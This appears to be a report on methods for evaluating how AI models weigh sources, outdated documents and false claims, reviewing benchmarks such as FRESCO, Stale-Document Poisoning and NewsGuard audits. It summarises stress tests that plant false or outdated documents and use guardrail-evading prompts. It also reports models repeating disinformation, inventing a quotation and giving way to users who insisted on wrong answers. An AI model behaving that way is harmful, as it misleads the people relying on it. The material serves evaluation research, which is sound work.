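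A model could score 100 by always following the source with the better record, so a perfect score does not show that it gives records the right weight. In a harder test, a source with 7 correct reports out of 8 would disagree with two independent sources that each had 6 out of 8. The two sources would be more likely to be right, by odds of 9 to 7, so a model that always followed the best record would fail. If one of the two had only copied the other, the single source would be more likely to be right, by 7 to 3, and a model that just counted sources would fail.

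The prompt also affects how much a model uses a track record. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B. It reached 64.4 points when they also organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing them. For Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout. An evaluator who gives such a rule is testing whether the model can follow it, and needs another run without the rule to see what the model does by default.

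The content of a report can also show how reliable it is. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same quantity. In some trials, one source reported impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. With a retention rate near 75%, the correct interval would be about 3.5 points wide.

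They measured how far the model's estimate moved towards that source:

*reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (source's estimate − average of the other sources)*

A value of 0 means the model stayed with the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the dissenting source's figure. In one case, the other sources averaged about 82%, the dissenting analyst gave 49%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 52% to 55%. The midpoint of that range gives a reliance of about 0.86. For numerical questions, this measure works better than a forced choice because it shows partial movement.

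Claude Opus 4.5 caught the impossible interval every time when it reviewed the claim alone. But when the source making the claim disagreed with all the others, Opus's average reliance on it across the three subjects tested was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Opus identified the flaw in the marketing example only 15% of the time, even when it reviewed that claim alone. An evaluator should therefore first check that the model can recognise the problem, and then test whether it uses that knowledge when sources disagree.

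Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical checks. They conclude that warnings made models more sceptical of everything, but some models became more selective. GPT-5.4's reliance fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones. The checklist is still unrealistic, because whoever writes it has to know what kind of error to expect.

### Do results with invented sources carry over to live search?

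The general finding carries over from Schuster and colleagues' invented sources to the real websites in Song and colleagues' searches. In both, the source affected what models chose even when the content stayed the same. The particular rankings are less likely to carry over. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would get that case wrong.

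The size of the effect may change too. Schuster and colleagues used short tables and had models answer without reasoning first. In a real search, a model may reason at length, open several pages, and have learned something about the claim in training. Some differences could weaken the effect of a name, while others, such as a familiar brand, could strengthen it.

Search also adds influences that a label-swap test deliberately removes. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) gave six models tools to search and read 15,476 articles across four collections of invented websites. In half the runs, they put one false but plausible article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy was 65.1% without that article and 18.2% with it, although the true claims appeared in several other articles and the model could search as much as it needed.

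This result may be consistent with the finding that repetition outweighs a source's authority, even though the repeated claim here was the true one. The models rarely searched further when the evidence conflicted, so they may have seen too few of the articles that confirmed the truth. The false article also had the top position and addressed the question's topic directly. A model's preference between two sources shown side by side cannot predict its answer if it reads only one of them. Shah and Ozgur describe their invented web as a complement to tests on the real one.

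An evaluator can connect the two kinds of test by saving the results of real searches and replaying them. The model sees the original results in the first replay, the same results without the sources' names in the second, and the results with the names swapped between sources in the third. Song and colleagues ran their hidden-name test this way. Across 11 agents, restoring the names raised the scores of favoured sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9.

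This method would come closer to testing factual answers if the questions had conflicting pages and a known answer, since choosing a hotel differs from deciding which claim is true. The model should also be able to open the saved pages, with names hidden or swapped there too. Running the test once with snippets alone and once with full pages would show whether the model relies less on the name when it reads the evidence.

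## Testing whether a model uses information that still holds

A page's date, like its publisher's name, can sway a model's answer. Often it should, because a recent page is more likely to reflect current rules. But a model that seems up to date may be choosing whichever page has a newer date, finding the latest document on the subject, or checking whether a document still applies to the question. These methods usually lead to the same answer, but not when a publisher puts a new date on an old page, when the question is about the past, or when the newest document announces a rule that has not yet taken effect. An evaluator has to build such cases deliberately, because an ordinary set of questions will contain few of them.

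### Preferring a newer date

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, rank the top 100 passages for each of 129 search queries by relevance. They then put an invented publication date at the start of every passage, changing nothing else, and had each model rank the list again. They dated the passage the model had ranked last 1 January 2025 and each other passage one year earlier than the one below it, so the top passage appeared to come from 1926.

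Passages moved between 1.8 and 5.3 places on average, depending on the model and the set of queries, and the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average. The largest move was 95 places, in a ranking by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that ranked by date alone would have reversed the list and made the top ten 90 years newer, so the dates had a limited effect on the rankings. Larger models generally moved passages less.

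Some of this movement may be noise. The top ten passages start with the oldest dates, so any passage that enters from below makes the group newer, even if the model is only reshuffling the list slightly at random. Ranking the list a second time without dates would show how much of the shift the dates caused.

Fang and colleagues also used pairs of passages that human assessors had judged equally relevant. They added the date 1980 to the passage the model preferred and 2025 to the other. Qwen2.5-72B then switched its choice in 8.9% of pairs on average, and Llama 3 8B in 25.2%. Adding any text might flip a few near ties, so an evaluator who repeats this test should also try giving the newer date to the passage the model already prefers. If the model still switches, a preference for new pages can't be the reason.

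Favouring newer pages is a fault when age is irrelevant to the question. An explanation of how kidneys filter blood does not become more relevant because its date is later, and the invented dates were unrelated to when the passages were written. A model that favours newer pages may pass over an authoritative older source. It also gives websites an easy way to rank higher, since a publisher can correct a typo and refresh the "last updated" line without changing the substance. In the same-sex marriage example, the update date on the Brilliant Maps page was much newer than its map. How much a date should count depends on how often the fact changes, so it matters a great deal for an exchange rate and not at all for the year of a battle.

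### Finding the latest document

When a question does ask about the current state of affairs, the risk is instead that an old page matches the question's wording better than the page that replaced it. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around this conflict. It tests re-rankers, the programs that reorder search results before a model reads them. Some re-rankers are themselves language models.

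The researchers took facts with recorded start and end dates from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. One such fact is Cristiano Ronaldo's football club, which was Juventus and later Al Nassr. They matched each fact with versions of the Wikipedia article from the period when it held. Each query comes with one passage that gives the latest fact and 50 that are either out of date or from a section of the current article that doesn't answer the question. Every query and passage has a timestamp. Half of the 7,316 queries specify "the most recent" holder of a position, while the other half only imply it by using the present tense. Three annotators checked 200 cases, and their majority choice matched the expected passage in 98.5% of them.

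The main score is mean average precision, which here is the average of 1 divided by the right passage's rank, multiplied by 100. A re-ranker that always put the right passage second would score 50. The 19 re-rankers scored between 24.0 and 66.3 on the explicit queries and between 24.3 and 62.9 on the implicit ones. A re-ranker based on GPT-4o placed the right passage in the top five 98.9% of the time but scored only 49.5 on the explicit queries, because it often ranked other passages above the right one. Such errors would do little harm to a model that reads five pages but a lot to one that copies the top result.

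Among the wrong passages that ranked above the right one, 84% to 98% were obsolete. An and colleagues conclude that re-rankers favour old passages that are rich in relevant detail. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how many of the wrong passages in the pool were obsolete. If 45 of the 50 were, a re-ranker that ignored dates would produce a figure near 90%. The scores themselves are better evidence that re-rankers often fail to put the latest fact first.

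The effect of wording varied by model. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, the best re-ranker on explicit queries, fell from 66.3 to 58.5 when the query only implied a request for the latest fact. Thirteen of the 19, however, did slightly or clearly better on the implicit queries. An evaluator should therefore use both wordings, since a model that relies on the word "latest" will fail many ordinary questions.

The researchers then searched for better instructions for Qwen3-Reranker-8B. A program repeatedly rewrote the instruction in response to ranking errors and combined the versions that worked best. They scored the results on FRESCO and on ordinary questions whose passages carried random dates, so that age was irrelevant.

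| Method | Latest fact needed | Age irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| Instruction tuned mainly for current facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Instruction tuned mainly for other questions | 68.9 | 62.3 |
| TempRALM, which adds a score for newness | 77.8 | 40.3 |

The first tuned instruction improved the FRESCO score by 27% but made results slightly worse elsewhere. TempRALM, an earlier method, did almost as well on FRESCO but lost a third of its accuracy on the questions where age was irrelevant. It would have scored highly on a benchmark made up only of questions about current facts, and this loss would not have shown up.

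FRESCO finds that models give dates too little weight, while the experiment with false dates finds that they give them too much. Both can be true of the same model if dates have a small effect on its rankings. That effect may be enough to change a ranking when the date is irrelevant, but not enough to outweigh a close match in wording when the right answer depends on the date.

A re-ranker can get a perfect score on FRESCO without judging whether information still holds. The correct answer to every query is the latest fact, so the re-ranker can always pick the newest passage that answers the question. CONFLICTS has the same limitation in its outdated-information category, where the expected response is to give the current answer. Neither benchmark tests whether a model would use the older document for a question about an earlier date.

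### Judging whether a document still applies

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, test validity more directly. They collected 317 reversals, cases in which an official source used to support one answer and now supports another: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. The US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* was a reversal of this kind. It ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine. A document from before 2024 that describes *Chevron* as good law is genuine and authoritative, but it no longer applies.

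Their first measure, P, covers only questions that the model answers correctly closed-book:

*P = right answers that turn wrong after an outdated document ÷ all right closed-book answers*

If a model answers 80 questions correctly closed-book, and 24 of those answers become wrong after it reads an outdated document, P is 24/80, or 30%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 21% to 41%. P is the harm rate for a search that returns only one outdated document.

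A model could bring P down to zero by ignoring documents, which would make search useless. The other measure, G, guards against this. The evaluator shows the model the same old document twice, with a question date before the document expired and then with one after:

*G = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it is superseded*

Suppose a model gives the old answer in 45 of 50 cases while the document is valid and in 40 of 50 once it no longer holds. G is 0.90 − 0.80, or 0.10. A sound model would score 1, and a model that always or never follows the document would score 0. When there are only two possible answers, the model is right in (1 + G)/2 of the cases, which is 55% here, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

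G is a net figure, however, so a fall of five old answers could mean that the model switched correctly in five cases, or correctly in ten and the wrong way in five. The evaluator should also report the share of pairs in which the model was right on both dates.

### Neutral prompts and instructions to follow the document

For most of their experiments on P, Ahmed and colleagues gave the model one sentence of evidence containing a year and a recommendation. In the neutral prompt, they presented it only as documentation from that year. In the "follow" prompt, they falsely described it as the most current documentation and told the model to prefer it to prior knowledge if the two conflicted. The table gives P under each prompt. All these models are open-weight and several generations old.

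| Domain | Qwen2.5-7B, neutral | Qwen2.5-7B, follow | Llama 3.1 8B, neutral | Llama 3.1 8B, follow | Qwen2.5-72B, follow | Llama 3.1 70B, follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 36% | 76% | 30% | 66% | 85% | 91% |
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% | 61% | 35% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% | 25% | 17% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% | 41% | 41% |

The neutral columns are closer to a real search, and they show substantial harm even without any pressure on the model. The "follow" columns partly measure obedience, because a user who tells a model to rely on a document has some reason to expect that it will. A sound model would still at least add that the advice has changed.

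The researchers tested the label and the instruction in the "follow" prompt separately to see which mattered, using a slightly different set of medical questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, P was 37% with neither, 61% with the "most current" label alone, 75% with the instruction alone and 76% with both. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label alone made no clear difference (30% to 34%), while the instruction raised P to 66%. A search tool that labels its results as current could therefore mislead some models even if nobody tells them to trust it.

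When the document was up to date, six Qwen and Llama models each answered 86 or 87 of the 87 medical questions correctly after reading it, and none of their previously correct answers became wrong. Their tendency to follow the document therefore corrected 97% to 100% of their errors, but the same tendency caused the harm in the table. Measuring only the corrections would have made these models look close to perfect.

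P also depends on how accurately the model judge grades answers. Ahmed and colleagues checked their judge against 200 human-labelled answers. It was right on 92.5% of them overall but only 84% of those about platform policy, so the policy row is the least certain.

The paper reports a smaller stress test on GPT-5.5 (version dated 23 April 2026). Closed-book, the model answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the domain. One outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine (89%), 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper doesn't state which prompt the model received. It reports these results beside those for the "follow" prompt, so GPT-5.5 probably had the same instruction, which makes the 89% a poor comparison with the neutral-prompt figures of 30% and 36%. The instruction can't fully explain the results, though,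 because the model kept 34 of its 46 right answers in law. The test does show that a model can know the current answer and still be misled by an outdated document. A new run, preferably with a neutral prompt, is needed to find out whether this is also true of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Dates alone and a stated end of validity

To measure G, the researchers used 50 reversals for which an official source shows when the old recommendation stopped applying. The prompts in each pair had the same document, question and answer options, and differed only in the date of the question. In one condition, the prompts gave the dates but not when the document stopped being valid. In two others, they also gave that end date, either in a sentence or in a small table. No prompt told the model to follow the document.

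| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Given only dates, even the larger models made the required switch in just 6 or 7 of the 50 pairs. When they were also given the document's expiry date, they made it nearly every time.

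A model given only a document from 2015 and a question dated 2024 can't tell from the dates whether anything changed in between, so it can succeed only if it remembers the change. Some of the failures may therefore reflect gaps in memory rather than poor judgement. To separate the two, an evaluator could first ask the model closed-book what the old and new rules are and when one replaced the other, and then calculate G only on the cases it knows. When the model is also told when the information stopped being valid, it only has to compare two dates. A score of 1.00 in that condition shows that the model can apply an expiry date, but in a real search it usually has to find that date first.

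A separate experiment shows how hard it is to judge from dates alone whether a recommendation still holds. The researchers gave two small models each medical recommendation with its date and the date of the question, and asked whether it was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B called all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but it said the same of 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B called 76 of the outdated ones uncertain. These judgements had little influence on the models' answers. Qwen had called the outdated recommendation uncertain for 49 questions that it had answered correctly without being given any sources. When it received those recommendations with an instruction to follow them, it answered 36 of the 49 wrongly.

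Because the models are open-weight, the researchers could also test whether the question's date caused the successful switches. They copied a model's internal state at that date's position from the prompt where the document was valid into the one where it had expired. In Qwen2.5-72B, this moved the preference between the two answers by 23.08 units, about the same as changing the date itself. Copying the state at the position of the document's date moved it by 0.04. The researchers had picked 20 cases in which the model switched correctly, so the result explains how the successes work but doesn't show how common they are.

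### Filtering out old documents before the model reads them

A search system could also remove the problem earlier, by ranking current documents above expired ones. Ahmed and colleagues tried a re-ranker on collections that held one current and two outdated documents per question. Its score for each document was:

*0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × newness + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing an earlier rule*

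With accurate dates, the re-ranker reduced the share of answers misled by outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points across two models and two domains. For GPT-4o in medicine, the share fell from 62% to 53%. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Without dates, the results ranged from 4 points better to about 1 point worse. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document.

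More than half the answers were still wrong in the best condition, possibly because the formula scales newness across the whole collection. If the documents span 40 years, one that is two years newer than another scores only 0.5 × 2/40, or 0.025, higher for newness, which a slightly closer match in wording can cancel. Giving newness more weight would help here but would again worsen results on questions where age is irrelevant, as happened with TempRALM. Recording the date when a document stops being valid avoids this trade-off, because it rules out the document only for questions to which the document no longer applies.

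### Outdated answers in ordinary use

The controlled experiments give the model an outdated document. To see whether outdated answers reach users, evaluators need to test complete products. The largest such test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced the answers in May and June 2025.

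The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. EBU's press release for the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), presents this as the share of answers that misrepresent the news, but the most common problem was poor sourcing (31%), which includes answers with no source at all. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with rates between 18% and 22% across the four assistants. The report lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems but doesn't count it separately, so these percentages don't measure how often an assistant gave an outdated answer.

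The examples are more useful for designing a test because they show that the same error can arise in different ways. Asked in late May who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis, who had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer but did not use it to correct the error. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot relied on an outdated BBC article from 2006 to report that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gemini misread a current source when it described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility while citing a White House page that showed it had already happened.

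Assistants had more problems with questions about fast-moving events than with questions about stable facts. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The questions also differ in difficulty, so changing facts may explain only part of the gap. The reviewers worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their content. Each prompt asked the assistant to use sources from the reviewer's broadcaster where possible, which may have led it to older pages. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study, from December 2024, to 37% in the later one.

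The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In January 2026, a Polish readership research organisation reported similar results after repeating the study in Polish, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026). In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

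For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and scored timeliness separately. Most answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* gives examples. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 for a weekly payment to asylum seekers, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Several chatbots correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days and wrongly to 2022 on others.

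Asking the same question every day exposes this last kind of failure, which would look like either a success or an error in a single run. Evaluators can then use the search log to help tell whether an old figure came from the model's memory or from an old page.

### Changing validity and the date stamp separately

A model passes this test if its answer changes when the valid information changes and stays the same when only the date stamp changes. The evaluator can check both with one pair of documents. Suppose a shop's 2024 policy allows returns for 30 days. A new policy, published in January 2026, allows 14 days and states that it replaces the old one for purchases from 1 March 2026. In half the trials, the evaluator changes the "last updated" date on the old page to May 2026 but not its text. The evaluator asks all the questions in June 2026.

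| Purchase date | Old page's stamp | Right answer | Model that follows the newest stamp | Model that always gives the latest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | 2024 | 30 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| 1 April 2026 | 2024 | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| 1 February 2026 | May 2026 | 30 days | 30 days | 14 days |
| 1 April 2026 | May 2026 | 14 days | 30 days | 14 days |

Both faulty models get half the answers right and have a G of 0, because neither model's answers depend on the purchase date. The new stamp changes every answer from the first model and none from the second. Testing only the stamp would therefore pass the first model, which can't answer questions about the past, and testing only questions about the present with accurate stamps would pass both.

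The replacement notice settles which rule applies, so a newer stamp on the old page should not change the model's answer. If the old page were the only evidence, a newer stamp would be a fair reason to trust it a little more, and a changed answer would not be a clear fault. In a harder version, the evaluator can follow the marker-free rule and remove the notice, leaving only the date each policy took effect. The model must then infer that the later policy ended the earlier one.

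The evaluator should compare the effect of the stamp with how often the model's answers change between identical runs. Even if a model handles all 50 independent cases correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate extends down to 93%.

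## Testing whether a model corrects false claims

When a model encounters a claim that was never true, rather than one that has become outdated, it can respond in several ways besides repeating or refuting it. An evaluator who marks each answer only as right or wrong will miss these differences.

### Grading the answer

In 2025, a Russian influence operation spread a fabricated story that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Suppose a user asks a model why he said it. An evaluator can give the answer one of five grades:

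| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeats the claim | He was angry that voters had ignored his warnings. |
| Declines | I can't comment on politicians' statements. |
| Answers without addressing the claim | Grosu leads Moldova's parliament and has often criticised Russia. |
| Contradicts the claim | He didn't say that. |
| Contradicts it with sound evidence | He didn't say that. The story comes from a network of pro-Kremlin sites, and the linked fact-check explains how it spread. |

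A model that contradicts unfamiliar claims out of habit can often get the fourth grade, but it needs relevant evidence to get the fifth. The evaluator has to open the linked pages before awarding the fifth grade.

The final answer needs to be scored separately from whether the model flags a false premise, because a model can flag the premise and still answer wrongly. Over four days, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of their questions about US and Canadian news, for example by attributing something to the wrong person. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so on at least 25% of them it flagged the false detail and still answered wrongly. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but answered 70% correctly, because its searches often found the right facts. On at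 least 11% of the questions, Grok answered correctly without warning the user that the premise was wrong.

A false claim can also stop a model from answering correctly even if the model doesn't adopt it, so a test that counts only adoptions can miss failures. Pagadala and colleagues gave models complete evidence for each question and added a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 12.6 points for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and by 32.9 points for Nvidia's Nemotron. Without this pressure, gpt-oss answered correctly in 468 cases. With it, the model failed in 67 of those, adopting the user's answer in 19, abstaining in 34, giving another wrong answer in 12 and failing to settle on a single answer in two.

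A correction may introduce a new error. In a trial before its ten-week test, Full Fact (2026) asked Grok about a rumour that the British government had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the country. Grok's answer correctly rejected the rumour but included an invented quotation from Mamdani. When Full Fact asked again after publishing its fact-check, the answer left out the quotation but included the false claim that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Graders should record such errors separately, since an answer can earn the top grade for the claim being tested and still mislead.

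### Neutral, leading and hostile questions

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests models on each false claim with three prompts. A neutral prompt asks whether the claim is true, a leading one assumes it is, and a hostile one is meant to get around the model's guardrails (Euronews, 2025). For the Grosu story, the prompts might be "Did Grosu liken Moldovans to sheep?", "Why did Grosu liken Moldovans to sheep?" and "Write a news report about Grosu's insult to Moldovans."

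Critics object that the leading and hostile prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that real users include people looking for confirmation and propagandists producing material in bulk. That justifies testing all three wordings but not averaging them, because a simple average assumes that a third of users are propagandists, and nobody knows whether that is true. The wordings also call for different responses. Declining is unhelpful when someone sincerely asks whether a story is true, but it is a good response to a request for a fabricated news report. NewsGuard's combined "fail rate" counts declining as a failure, so an evaluator who adopts its method should report the five grades separately for each wording.

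Models can also fail on neutral questions. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that six of ten chatbots presented the Grosu story as fact when NewsGuard asked whether he had made the remark.

### NewsGuard's audits

In August 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, on ten false claims then circulating in the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they repeated the claims in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The remaining answers, in which the chatbots debunked the claim, therefore also rose:

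| Outcome | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Declined | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |

The chatbots became more likely both to repeat falsehoods and to correct them. Across all prompts, including those the chatbots declined, the share of responses that repeated a falsehood rose by 17 points. Among only the prompts they answered, it rose by 9 points, from 26% (18 of every 69) to 35%. The 17-point rise is the better measure of additional misinformation, because a user who hears "I don't know" has not been told something false.

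NewsGuard attributes the increase to web search, which it says exposed chatbots to polluted information, but its comparison can't establish this. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers had made two changes since the earlier audit: they gave the chatbots access to the web and made them answer more prompts. A model that stopped declining would repeat more falsehoods even if it never searched. The developers had also replaced most of the underlying models, and NewsGuard had replaced the claims. The problem is clearest with Perplexity, which debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated 46.67% of the new claims a year later, although it was a search service in both years. To isolate the effect of search, NewsGuard would have had to test the same models on the same claims on the same day, with search on and off. Researchers who did roughly this with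 claims from PolitiFact and Community Notes found that search usually helped, though not for every model.

The July column gives another reason for caution. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a repetition rate of 20%, only two points higher than the previous August. The rate then rose 15 points in a single month, and search can hardly have been introduced across the industry in that time. NewsGuard suggests that July's results were better than June's because there were fewer fast-moving stories, which give fact-checkers little time to publish anything a chatbot could find.

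Such swings are likely with only ten claims. Suppose the share of prompts that fool the chatbots varies between claims with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is then about 8 points for the average over ten claims and about 11 points for the difference between two rounds, so a rise of 17 points would be only one and a half standard errors. Testing more chatbots on the same ten claims wouldn't reduce this uncertainty.

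The scores for individual chatbots are less certain still. Claude had the lowest rate, repeating falsehoods in 10% of its answers, or 3 of 30 if each claim appeared in three wordings. The 95% Wilson interval is 3% to 26% for Claude and 30% to 64% for Perplexity, which repeated falsehoods in 14 of 30. These intervals are too narrow because the three prompts about each claim are closely related. The gap between these two chatbots is probably real, but the ranking of those in the middle, four of which scored between 36% and 40%, is unreliable.

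Later rounds have not made the trend clear. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of "more than 28%" for eleven chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. This is higher than the July 2025 rate but lower than the August 2025 rate, and it predates the leading models of December 2026. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) describes another round with eleven chatbots and ten claims, but its public summary gives no rate.

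NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to NewsGuard (2025), developers use its data to fine-tune AI models and build guardrails for them, so a finding that chatbots can't recognise unreliable sources helps advertise its product. This doesn't mean the results are wrong, and NewsGuard offers prompts and examples to researchers who ask. But someone without a commercial interest should grade a sample of the answers before anyone relies on the figures.

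### Asking before and after a correction appears

New claims are difficult for models largely because no one has published a correction yet. Full Fact made use of this in a trial that began in February 2026. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok 4 and three Gemini models shortly before publishing their article, then again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, but an error rate can't be calculated without the total number of claims tested.

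The second round shows whether a model uses a correction once one exists. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window corrected itself after Full Fact published its article. For an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II space mission, Grok and one Gemini model corrected themselves and cited the fact-check, but two other Gemini models continued to call the picture real. Anyone repeating this design should also re-ask some questions for which no correction has appeared, because the answers may change from day to day anyway.

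The companies' objections are useful for designing such a test. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used its developer interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. A model that can't see an image should say so, and the evaluator needs to know whether the model could see it. Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models, and that its own website "consistently debunked" the same claims on a retest. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were presumably online, so it is closer to a repeat of the second round than of the first.

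### The sources behind a correction

A model can find plenty of corrections to older claims, so tests with such claims can focus on which sources it uses. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, selected 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, with 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs. In the second half of 2025, they tested four assistants on every claim, using the assistants' public websites with search switched on. Half the prompts presented the user as a "fact-checker" who wanted to verify the claim, and half as a "believer" who wanted to confirm it.

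The researchers measured the credibility of the cited websites, mostly with ratings from the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check, and left out sites with no rating. To measure what they call groundedness, they also split each answer into factual statements and had a language model judge whether the cited pages supported them.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Statements with support | Statements with credible support |
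|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% |

The user's role had little effect on the credibility of the sources cited. When the user was a believer, GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, and GPT-5's share of credible ones fell from 72.8% to 69.9%. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases. The topic mattered more. For claims about the war in Ukraine, 4.6% of GPT-4o's sources were non-credible, and the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

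A low average rate of citing non-credible sources can hide serious failures. Qwen Chat rarely cited such sources, but when it did, they supported about 60% of the factual statements in the answer. A user would prefer ten answers that each cite one weak source to a single answer based almost entirely on propaganda, though the average might be the same.

These rates don't measure whether the assistants corrected the claims, because Vykopal and colleagues did not score that. An answer could endorse a false claim while supporting every other statement with a reputable page. It could also legitimately cite a propaganda site to show where a claim came from. Since GPT-4o and GPT-5 each cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations, the test mostly shows how assistants behave when someone has already fact-checked the claim. The evaluator should also grade whether each answer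 corrects the claim, then compare the sources cited in successful and failed corrections.

GPT-5 switched itself into a "thinking" mode in 58 of 600 conversations. In those conversations, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. The mode may not have caused this difference, because GPT-5 may have switched to it for claims that had better sources. To show that the mode caused the difference, a test would have to assign it at random.

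### Whether the reader notices

A correction helps only if the user notices it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) examines how models phrase corrections and what readers take from them. The researchers turned exam questions into true and false statements in five languages and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not test search. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned the statement while asking for search terms or papers.

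When the user asked for such help, the models pushed back against 65.3% of the false statements. They often did so indirectly, for example by calling a false statement an oversimplification. Of all the answers, 29.4% mixed pushback with agreement or praise, compared with 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. The models pushed back less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

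*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports an experiment with 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's answer. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even after explicit refutation, English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback. The answers averaged nearly 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback, so many readers may have missed it.

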